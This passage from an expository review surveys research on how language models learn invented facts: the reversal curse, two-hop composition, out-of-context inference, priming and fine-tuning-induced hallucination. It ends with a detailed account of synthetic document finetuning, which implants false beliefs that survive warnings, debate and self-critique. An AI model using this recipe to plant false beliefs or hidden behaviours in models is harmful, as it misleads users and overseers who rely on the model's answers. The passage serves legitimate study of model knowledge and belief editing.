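Some evidence suggests that the models learned facts as well. They got slightly better at predicting new documents when they had trained on other documents about the same events. Training on the bare fact sheets helped least with the questions, even though the models memorized the sheets almost completely. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding about varied wording, although there were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the models also trained on each sheet more times.

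FictionalQA doesn't undermine the 96.6% from the biographies, because that test required the exact answer, usually from at least a hundred possibilities. Familiarity with the biographies' style wouldn't reveal where Anya studied. But FictionalQA does show that experiments with realistic invented text need a control group of invented texts that the model wasn't trained on. Without the control in the second row of the table, the first row would look like clear evidence of learning from fiction.

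### Facts that work in only one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used invented celebrities to show that a model trained on a fact in one order can fail to recall it in the other. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) gives an example from their data: Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training sentences about her always put her name before the description. After fine-tuning on them, a model given the description is no more likely to produce "Daphne Barrington" than random words.

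The loss formula helps explain the cause. When a sentence puts the name before the film, a model that predicts text from left to right is trained to predict the film from the name. It is trained to predict the name from the film only if some sentence puts the film first. These are different prediction tasks, even though a person would see them as the same fact.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On one reversal task, Llama scored 0%, while GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80%. A modified method of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed a more direct remedy. They train on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but the names intact, so the model would also read "A Journey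 Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington". They argue that trillions of words of ordinary text don't solve the problem, because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may never appear in the other order.

The way a text presents a fact also matters. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented 20 countries, each with a capital that is famous for some animal. One set of texts stated the facts plainly, in ten wordings, such as "The capital of Andoria is Copperton." The other set required the reader to infer them. For example, a passage would give each of several cities a colour, including green for Copperton, and then mention that Andoria's capital is green.

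Llama 3 8B answered every direct question correctly after training on either set of texts. On reversed questions, it scored 52.5% after the plain texts and 97.5% after the indirect ones. On questions such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for, it scored 38.8% and 92.5%. After the plain texts, the model was also about as likely to continue with "Copperton" after "the capital of Andoria is *not*" as after "the capital of Andoria is". It seems to have learned that the words belong together without learning how they are related. The test covered only twenty countries, but the same pattern appeared in a 70-billion-parameter Llama and in Gemma 7B.

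The reversal failure is therefore best explained by left-to-right training on facts that appear in one order, rather than by a general inability to reverse a relation. Changing the text or the training objective can largely remove it. Researchers have seen the failure in models pretrained on natural text as well as on invented facts, and they now plan their experiments around it.

### Joining two facts

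Composition means joining separately learned facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented a saga in which Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Answering the two-step question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" requires combining both facts. They fine-tuned four models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, on each fact in 30 wordings. For 450 such pairs of facts, they also trained the models on the two-step question and its answer. They then tested the models on the two-step questions for 243 other pairs.

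The models did well when they could write out the intermediate step, naming Hay before the city. Although they could recall each fact perfectly, they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Putting both facts in the same training document produced some success without written-out reasoning, and so did making the second fact real. In the second case, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that Scala is the favourite programming language of an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and then asked who created her favourite language. The model already knew Scala's creator from pretraining. Over 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so it could not have scored 100%. The pretraining data couldn't have included Nadia's tastes, and the fine-tuning data didn't mention who created Scala, so the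 correct answers are good evidence that the model combined the two facts.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested how pretraining affects a model's ability to combine facts. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a friend and an enemy, and split them into two halves with no relationships between them. All the models were trained on five varied biographies of each person. Most were also trained on two-step statements about one half, the "exposed" people, such as that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two-step questions about three quarters of the exposed people, and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the other half. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

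Without the two-step statements, a 124-million-parameter model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about the held-out people and 1% of two-step questions. Models with 354 and 774 million parameters did no better on the two-step questions. With the best mixture of two-step statements, two-step accuracy rose to 76% for exposed people who were not in the fine-tuning questions. For held-out people, it stayed at 1% to 2% under all nine kinds of added text. A model of the same size with a Llama-style design gave similar results.

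Karmim and colleagues conclude that models need exposure to such combinations before they can combine facts without writing out the steps. But the 76% accuracy may not come from combining facts. A statement that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford already answers the question of where his friend was born, so a model could recall it without knowing who the friend is. With only statements that also named the friend, Delia Crane, accuracy stayed at 2%. The researchers also report that in the best condition, when a model answered both single-fact questions correctly, it got the two-step question right 60% of the time, compared with 76% overall. If the model were combining the facts, knowing both should have helped. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable method.

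### Why the second step fails

A model passes its input through a stack of layers, from bottom to top. To answer immediately where Russ's spouse was born, it has to identify Hay in the lower layers and then find Hay's birthplace in the upper ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an 8-layer model from scratch on 40,000 facts about abstract symbols and 273,600 two-step combinations. They left 5% of the facts out of every combination, so the model learned these only individually. After long training, it could use one of these facts as the first step in a new combination, but not as the second, however long training continued.

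The researchers found that the model had usually identified the intermediate symbol by the fifth layer and that the failure occurred after that. When a model learns only that Hay was born in Showing, the lower layers can do the whole lookup, and the upper layers only convert the result into an output. The upper layers are therefore not trained to find Hay's birthplace when the lower layers produce Hay as the intermediate result.

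If this explanation is right, passing the input through the same layers twice should help, because the second lookup can then use the same parameters as the first. This looped design raised accuracy from near chance to 97% when the second fact was a reserved one, and to 84% when both were. On real facts in ordinary language, accuracy was 79% and 66%, respectively. These results make it unlikely that missing knowledge caused the failure.

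The explanation also fits the earlier experiments. Karmim and colleagues' held-out people never appeared in a combination, so the upper layers weren't trained on their facts. Pretraining probably did train Llama 3 8B to use Scala's creator as a second step, which would explain why it sometimes succeeded with Nadia, though nobody has tested this directly. Written-out reasoning avoids the obstacle because once the model writes "Hay", the name becomes input to the bottom layer.

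### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

Experiments on combining invented facts mostly use small models. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models of 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with reasoning switched off. One comparison used chains of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. The memory condition counted only chains whose individual facts the model knew. The prompt condition supplied the facts but replaced every name with an invented one, so that memory couldn't help, and mixed in 16 decoy chains.

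DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined two facts correctly 100% of the time when the facts were in the prompt, and 37% to 64% of the time from memory. With four facts, Kimi was still correct 81% of the time from the prompt, while no model exceeded 12% from memory. The use of invented names shows that a model can combine facts it has not seen before if they are in the prompt.

Even then, the form of the facts matters. When the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, the same models named a direct neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time.

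In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) checked more carefully whether a model knows the facts it fails to combine. They counted a failure only if the model had given the same correct answer to several wordings of each question about a date. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters passed this test about equally often, but when they had to put two known dates in order, they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time. With six dates, all the models in the comparison failed at least two thirds of the time. Letting the models write out their reasoning cut the failures by a factor of three to five. In a small test with invented families, places and numbers described in the prompt, one 7-billion-parameter model still failed most of the 36 questions whose parts it had answered correctly. Having the facts in the prompt makes composition easier, but a small model can still fail when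 the task is harder.

### Consequences that no document states

Tests that require a model to combine invented facts can establish grade 2 newness about as cleanly as any experiment could, as long as the combined answer is not in the training data. In these tests, models reach grade 2 fairly reliably when they can write out the steps, and sometimes without writing them out when one of the facts is already familiar.

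Most leading models can now reason in writing before they answer, so failures to combine facts without written reasoning limit users less. These failures are more relevant to training. A model doesn't write out reasoning while it trains on a document, and these experiments give little sign that it works out and stores the consequences of separate facts during training. If it has read that Russ married Hay, and elsewhere that Hay was born in Showing, it will usually have to combine the two facts when someone asks where Russ's spouse was born.

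It is unclear how far this applies to the largest models. Karmim and colleagues argue that size wouldn't help, because more parameters can't replace a missing training signal. Detkov and colleagues measured 37% to 64%, far above 1%, but their models were much larger and had also learned real facts from natural text. Some documents may have discussed the facts together, even though Detkov and colleagues removed chains with obvious shortcuts. No experiment here separates the effect of size from that of richer text.

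The use of templates is another reason for doubt. Karmim and colleagues used only two relationships, friend and enemy, and short sentences that kept the facts about the held-out people apart. A real biography might mention a marriage and the spouse's birthplace in the same paragraph, and having facts together like this was enough to help in the experiment by Balesni and colleagues. The obvious next test would be to include varied invented documents in a large model's pretraining data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether documents like theirs would have a measurable effect if they made up 0.0005% of the training data instead of 5%.

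## Experiments on inferences that no training document states

A model only has to combine two stated facts to work out where Russ's spouse was born. Other experiments require it to act on a description it has only read, or to infer a fact that thousands of documents provide indirect evidence for but none states.

### Acting on a description

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots, each with a peculiar habit. Pangolin answers every question in German, for example, and Aardvark answers with a country's international calling code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA models on descriptions of these chatbots, without any examples of their replies. They then asked a question in English, in a prompt that named Pangolin as the chatbot answering but didn't mention German. The model passed if it replied in German.

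When the training data repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% across the seven habits. It had scored 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When the data described each chatbot in 300 different wordings, the model scored 17%. Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions, so the difficulty was in acting on them, and larger models did this better.

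When the prompt gave only the name of Pangolin's maker, Latent, the model also had to remember which chatbot Latent had released. The best average score was 9%. But with one version of the prompt, GPT-3 models gave most of their answers as Latent's chatbot in German, which is hard to explain unless they combined the two facts.

The descriptions also affected what a model learned by trial and error. A LLaMA model wrote film reviews in response to a prompt about Pangolin, and earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. After 500 training steps, a model trained on documents about Pangolin wrote 88% of its reviews in German. A model whose documents left Pangolin out never earned the points for German.

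### Piecing together a hidden fact

In those experiments, some document always states the chatbot's habit. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) left out any statement of the fact to be inferred. They gave five real cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on roughly 5,000 statements per city about its distance and direction from other places. No document identifies City 50337 as Paris. One statement puts it about 16,900 km from Sydney, which narrows its location to a circle on the globe. Accurate distances from two more places are normally enough to fix a single point. The researchers added some noise to the distances and used only places at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city wouldn't reveal the answer.

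When asked which city the code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average. It gave 57% probability to the correct local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries, although the documents contained nothing about food. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

In another task, the model was trained only on inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. It could then write definitions for most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, and work out the input from an output. The reversal failure doesn't seem to apply to this task, probably because the model could already invert functions. It did worse on functions that both multiplied and added, and was only slightly better than the baseline at composing two functions.

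A third task used coins that landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no single document could reveal the answer. The models' stated probabilities were often inaccurate, but they differed enough for the researchers to identify the coin used in training for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, again without written reasoning, and GPT-3.5 did worse than after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used many more examples, but going from 10 to 200 in the prompt barely helped. Training itself therefore probably linked the code name to Paris, and the fine-tuned model is unlikely to have been recalling a few distances and working out the answer when asked.

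These are real inferences at grade 2, but models made them unreliably even in data sets designed for them. The researchers thought models of that time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

### From behaviour back to the chatbot

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model that has read that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German can recognize Pangolin from a conversation in German. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots: Pangolin; Albatross, which answers yes-or-no questions incorrectly; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then put sample replies in the prompt, without a name, and asked the model what it was called and how it behaved.

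GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when it had seen no replies, and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, so the German replies account for only part of the 84%. They raised the odds of "Pangolin" from about 1 to 1 to at least 5 to 1, whereas a careful reader of the descriptions would have been almost certain of the name.

GPT-4o didn't reliably identify the other two chatbots, and it was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of vowels. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. Imran and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini is too small, but two models and one success are too few to establish an effect of size.

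A follow-up experiment gave some further support. The researchers trained models in seven rounds on replies in which more and more of the words began with vowels. The GPT-4o model already trained on documents about the chatbots reached 50% after four rounds, while one without that earlier training needed all seven. Training on documents about Axolotl made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini.

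### One mechanism for sound inference and hallucination

The inference that City 50337 is Paris is correct, but the same process might also lead a model to conclusions that don't follow. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that it does. Suppose a model learns from its training data that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and separately that Raul lives in Paris. It can sensibly infer that Raul speaks French. If it learns instead that Alice lives in France and codes in Java, and that Raul lives in France, it might follow the same pattern and infer that Raul codes in Java, but living in France doesn't cause anyone to use Java.

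To test this, the researchers divided a list of fictitious people into five groups and gave each group a pair of properties, such as a city and a language. The training data included everyone's city but the languages of only 20% of them. The models had to predict the languages of the rest. The researchers used true pairs of cities and languages, cities with the wrong languages, and three other arbitrary pairings.

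The score is the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates. In the test on cities and languages, the candidates are the five cities and the five languages. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the expected answer first. If the expected answer is a language, a model that ranked all the languages above the cities, but in random order, would average 2.

| Model | City, real language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
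|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models extended at least some of the arbitrary pairings to new people, sometimes from as few as four complete examples per group. They did this much less consistently than with the real languages. Mistral's score of 2.10 on wrong languages is no better than a model would get from knowing only that the answer is a language, and two of Qwen's scores are worse than that.

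#### Why training fills the gap

Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a very small network that has a single attention layer. Its value matrix extracts information from the words in the prompt, and its output matrix turns that information into scores for possible answers. Multiplying the two matrices gives a combined matrix that can produce exactly the same scores. The researchers trained one network with separate matrices and another with the combined matrix, both on a symbolic version of the task. Both networks learned the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices could predict the missing properties.

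A simplified example shows why. The training data determines three of the four entries in this table, and x is the link between Raul and French:

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

Any value of x fits the data, so the answer depends on which solution training tends towards. With a combined matrix, it tends towards the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here the norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest when x = 0, so the network's output doesn't favour any language for Raul. With separate matrices, training tends towards the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which favours tables whose rows share a few simple patterns. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 when x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x = 1, so training fills in the missing entry by copying Alice's row.

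Nothing in this calculation depends on what the columns mean. If the second column is Java, x is still 1.

In the full theorem, the scores for facts in the training data beat every wrong answer by at least 1. For a person with a missing property, the expected answer wins by at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train is the number of people in each group with both properties in the training data, and m_test is the number with only one. With 4 and 16 people, the margin is at least 0.5. Even one complete example per group makes it positive, which would explain why the models needed so few.

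The theorem assumes a single layer with a fixed attention pattern, so it shows that one mechanism can produce both kinds of inference, but not that it does so in Llama or Gemma. In the experiment with real languages, the models could also have inferred Raul's language without learning anything from Alice, by combining his city with what they already knew from pretraining, that Parisians speak French. They couldn't do this for the arbitrary pairings, which may be why they did worse on them. The evidence that large models readily extend arbitrary associations is therefore better than the evidence that a single mechanism explains both kinds of inference.

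### When an extrapolation is warranted

"Hallucination" is also a slightly odd name for the Java answer, because the answer is scored as correct. In the invented data, everyone in Raul's group codes in Java.

A model is justified in extrapolating from an invented property when the training texts, combined with real-world facts that the invention doesn't change, make the conclusion certain or clearly more likely than the alternatives. For example, Latent's chatbot answers in German because it is Pangolin. City 50337 is Paris because no other major city fits the distances. Raul probably speaks French because people usually speak the language of the place where they live.

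A model is only associating two properties when it links them just because they appeared together, and nothing suggests that one leads to the other. For example, if the owners of three invented orrenite mines play chess, a model has no good reason to say that the owner of a fourth does too.

A repeated pattern in invented data can support an inference, but only about the data. If every person in a data set who lives in France codes in Java, and every other country has its own programming language, a reader should start to suspect that the author followed a rule. Java is then a good guess for the next person in the data set who lives in France, but not for real programmers there.

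A correct answer doesn't show which of these a model is doing. Comparing real pairings with arbitrary ones, as Huang and colleagues did, is more informative. If a model extends both equally readily, it isn't taking into account whether the properties are related.

### A simpler account: one added direction

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined the internal workings of a larger model, Gemma 3 12B. They fine-tuned it on the tasks with hidden cities and functions, and on a task where it had to choose either always the risky option or always the safe one. They trained a small add-on to a single layer instead of adjusting the whole model.

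At each layer, a model represents text as long lists of numbers, called vectors. The add-on pushed these vectors along nearly the same line for every input, even an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, though it could have changed them differently each time. The researchers then discarded the add-on and trained one fixed vector, called a steering vector, to add to the model's vectors instead. For cities and functions, they added it only at the code name. The steering vector did at least as well as the add-on on the tests of inference.

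Their explanation is that the model already has an internal representation of Paris, connected to France, French food and everything else it has learned about the city. Training only has to find a vector that makes "City 50337" work like "Paris", and the other answers follow. For the model trained to choose safe options, the vector pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering", but also towards the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". A vector pointing towards a general concept might also explain another result. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes how training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it act more generally as if it came from that century.

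This account makes the inferences less mysterious, but they are still correct. Fitting the distances still requires identifying Paris among all possible cities. But the process depends on the model already having a suitable concept, and the model has no direction for the hardness of a mineral that nobody has described.

The evidence has gaps. The vectors for cities and functions didn't resemble the obvious difference between the real name and the code name, and repeated training runs produced quite different vectors. Models fine-tuned with add-ons to all the layers, a more usual method, almost completely failed the tests on cities and functions, so the single-layer result may not describe what happened inside GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues also didn't test arbitrary pairings like those of Huang and colleagues. Their vectors and the matrix argument could both be right, because the vectors explain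 how training can attach a new name to a familiar concept, while the matrix argument explains how it can link two properties that had no connection before.

### One surprising fact that leaks

In both accounts, training on a narrow set of texts can change answers about other things. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*. Their data set, Outlandish, contains 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain truths through falsehoods to scrambled words. Each text has one of twelve keywords, all of them colours, places, jobs or foods. For example, one text about hurricanes ends with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

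The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, mixed in with ordinary training data. After the hurricane text, the model sometimes gave vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin or polluted water. Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it as

priming score = average of (Pr(keyword | prompt) after training ÷ Pr(keyword | prompt) before)

where the average is over unrelated prompts on the same theme. If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of polluted water is" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, that prompt contributes 100. Because the score is a ratio, it can be large even when the model would still rarely produce the word.

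The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability before training. Priming was common if the model initially gave the keyword less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the text, and rare otherwise. This relationship held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce it. There was much less priming when prompts were on a different theme from the text, such as countries or jobs after a text about a colour.

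Two remedies reduced the leak while the model still learned the text:

- **Stepping stones.** A rewritten text introduces the surprising idea gradually, so that the keyword is less of a shock when it comes. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama.
- **Ignoring the largest updates.** The training program discards the largest 8% of the changes to the parameters and keeps the rest. In PaLM 2, the median reduction was 96%.

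The stepping-stone result is good evidence that surprise causes priming, because the rewriting made the keyword less surprising while keeping the claim. But the researchers tested the rewriting only on the 48 texts with the strongest priming, and the effect on ordinary texts may be smaller. A 96% reduction would still leave a score of 100 at 4. The researchers don't know why discarding the largest changes works, or why priming rose with memorization in PaLM 2 but not in the other models.

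*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with Outlandish, found that claims contradicting common knowledge also last longest. Models retained them for tens of thousands of training steps but lost mundane and scrambled texts much sooner. An invention that conflicts with what a model has already learned can therefore be unusually persistent and likely to leak.

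### New facts can damage old answers

Fine-tuning on new facts can damage a model's recall of old ones, as Zucchet and colleagues found with invented biographies. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, showed this with real facts and a PaLM 2 model. They asked the model each question many times with different example prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

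The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and they did little harm until it had learned them. Across all the mixtures, this formula fitted the test accuracy well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. For a training set in which half of the facts were unknown, learning all of the unknown facts would lower accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after full training.

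The damage was clearest when every training fact was unknown to the model. On questions the model had consistently answered correctly before fine-tuning, accuracy was 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% if it continued to the end. Stopping early avoids most of the harm, but the model then doesn't learn most of the new facts. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" also prevented the decline, but the model then answered only slightly more than half of the questions.

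Gekhman and colleagues avoided made-up facts because they thought these might behave differently from real ones. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found the same effect with 3,000 invented people. They worked mainly with a small Qwen model and confirmed their main results in Llama and in Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters. They first taught the model facts about 2,000 of these people, so they knew exactly which facts were new. When all the training questions about one attribute, such as university, were about unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. Its accuracy on questions about the real world also fell.

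A small number of new facts lowered accuracy much more when the training data included no familiar facts of the same type. The researchers traced this to attention. After training on facts about unfamiliar people, the model gave less weight to the name in the question and more to the surrounding words, so its answers were more likely to fit the wording but not the person. Adding some familiar facts at the end of training restored much of the attention to the name and most of the accuracy.

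The errors spread mainly through shared wording. Training on new facts in one reasoning task lowered accuracy on that task by 25.6%. It lowered accuracy by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Mistaken inferences from the new facts should produce the opposite pattern, so these results are good evidence that the errors come from association.

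*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) also identifies interference as a main cause and reports that models forget more when new facts overlap more with stored ones. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists other controlled studies that found more hallucination after training on unknown facts, including in longer answers.

Invented facts don't have to cause this damage, however. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) teaches a model facts about fictitious people before training it to write about them, so that the writing task never requires facts it doesn't know. Models trained this way wrote more accurate long answers about real subjects than models trained on real data with the other methods compared. Without the first stage, the same invented data gave the worst results of all. GPT-4 wrote the data, so imitating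 a stronger model may explain some of the improvement, but the difference between the two versions suggests that the order of training matters more than whether the people exist.

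## Experiments that implant false facts: how deep the belief goes

Recipes all over the web give 350°F (177°C) as the baking temperature for cakes, so the false claim of 450°F (232°C) contradicts much of what a model has already seen in training. A model trained on documents with the wrong temperature might come to treat it as true, or might only repeat it when asked about cakes. Slocum and colleagues designed their tests of belief depth to distinguish these outcomes. The tests cover related tasks, challenges to the claim, and the model's internal representations.

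### How to implant a claim

Their recipe for SDF has four steps:

1. The researchers start from the universe context, here a world where professional bakers recommend 450°F, use frozen butter and add olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter.
2. A language model lists types of document that could mention these practices, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then proposes particular documents of each type, writes them at about 500 tokens each, and revises them.
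3. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each of the 40,000 documents and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They fine-tune a chat model on the mixture. The model predicts the next token, as in pretraining, but its predictions of the tag don't count towards the loss.

The tag and the web pages help keep the claim out of conversations where it doesn't belong. One set of documents gave false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model trained on these documents worked the results into a scene when it was asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. With the tag, the model can learn to expect the subject after the tag instead of everywhere.

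Models usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For the more plausible claims, a small set of documents repeated many times worked about as well as a large set. Implausible claims needed more distinct documents. For example, one implausible claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment and that reviewers obey it. Belief in this claim fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers used 2,000 repeated documents instead of 40,000 different ones, with the same amount of training.

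Revising the documents helped mainly because it removed contradictions with the universe context and stated the claim more directly. The documents' realism and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them mattered much less.

Models trained on paraphrases of the universe context did as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks where the claim was only indirectly relevant. This resembles the result with invented biographies, where varied wording made facts usable in questions. It also suggests that SDF's success may depend less on inference than it appears to. Among 40,000 varied documents about very hot ovens, some probably discuss burns, energy bills and worn-out equipment, so the model may have been trained on some of the consequences that it later appears to work out.

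### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility. The cutoff is the date when the model's original training data ends.

| Grade | Claims | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days and never imposed the tariffs | Nothing about the event |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | Reports of the real result |
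| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air | Technical facts that conflict with it |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that rules it out |

The cake claim counts as egregious, so the running example is one of the harder cases.

Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B, with a separate fine-tuned copy for each claim. The researchers compared SDF with two methods that take less computation. The first was prompting. A model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), and the researchers kept the one that worked best. The second was direct weight editing with AlphaEdit, an algorithm that locates the layer where a model stores an association, such as the one between cake baking and 350°F, and changes the parameters so that the model associates cake baking with 450°F instead.

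Weight editing did badly on almost everything, often changing one aspect of a claim without the rest. AlphaEdit works on short associations, like replacing Paris with Rome as the capital of France, so the researchers had to break each universe context into a long list of single-sentence edits. The results show that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a whole story, which it was not built to do.

Prompting and SDF were much closer, at least until somebody challenged the model:

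| Test | Example | Prompting | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | Usually uses the claim, except when egregious | Usually uses the claim, except when egregious |
| Causal consequence | Advise a commercial bakery on heat safety | Usually uses the claim | Usually uses the claim |
| Rough estimate | Estimate bakeries' spending on equipment maintenance | Usually uses the claim | Usually uses the claim |
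| Warning | Answer after being told that recent training included something false | Often drops the claim | Mostly keeps it |
| Self-critique | Find what is false in a text that agrees with the claim | Often finds it | Usually misses it, except when egregious |
| Debate | Defend the claim over four turns against another model | Often gives way | Mostly keeps it |

### What the practical tests measure

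The questions about consequences don't mention the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a maintenance budget, where the model has to account for a hotter oven wearing out sooner. A model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Belief also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

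Another language model scored the answers by comparing each one with descriptions of the true and false worlds. It excluded answers that could fit either. If 30 answers out of 100 fit the false world, 10 fit the true one and 60 are ambiguous, the score is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Some scores are hard to compare because they cover different shares of the answers. On open questions about events after the cutoff, for example, the original model declined to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned models about a fifth of the time.

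The numerical estimates are also weaker evidence than they seem. One false claim was that traders unconsciously set prices according to the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Three versions of the model estimated the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance in the north-eastern United States. The SDF model estimated $66 million. The prompted model used the Fibonacci claim in its reasoning and estimated $23 million, but the weight-edited model did not use it and estimated $23.4 million, so there is little sign that the claim affected the prompted model's estimate.

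Still, the model's behaviour has changed. When it sets a smart oven to 450°F for a cake, it is acting on the false claim instead of just repeating it, and the prompts for these tasks look nothing like the training documents. But its conclusions hold only if the invented facts are true, so a maintenance budget based on them would be wrong for real bakeries.

### Belief under challenge

In reality, Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, with 59% against. The researchers told the SDF model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. It still reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model gave the real result.

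The debates were a fairly gentle test of the implanted belief. In the published debate about Kansas, the opposing model mostly argued that such a narrow margin could not have changed the law so quickly. That argument is weak and accepts the false result, when the model could have made the much better argument that the amendment failed.

Slocum and colleagues gave the trained model a simulated web search that returned a detailed description of the real event, and its belief in the false claim fell substantially. This is poor evidence of hidden knowledge, because the original model, which had not been trained on the claim, changed its answers to a similar degree when the search returned the false description. Models change their answers to match authoritative-looking documents in the prompt, whether those documents are true or false.

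More reasoning didn't help the models find the error either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, and used four methods to make it reason longer and more critically. None of them consistently reduced belief in the claims. The model changed its position during its reasoning at most 10% of the time. In one answer about cakes, it wrote that 350°F is common advice but still gave 450°F as its answer.

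The experiment stopped at about 1,200 tokens, beyond which Qwen only repeated itself. A model that can use longer reasoning well might do better, especially if its training has rewarded it for finding its own mistakes. Greater size alone didn't help. Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones believed the implanted claims at least as much as the smaller ones.

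### Where belief breaks

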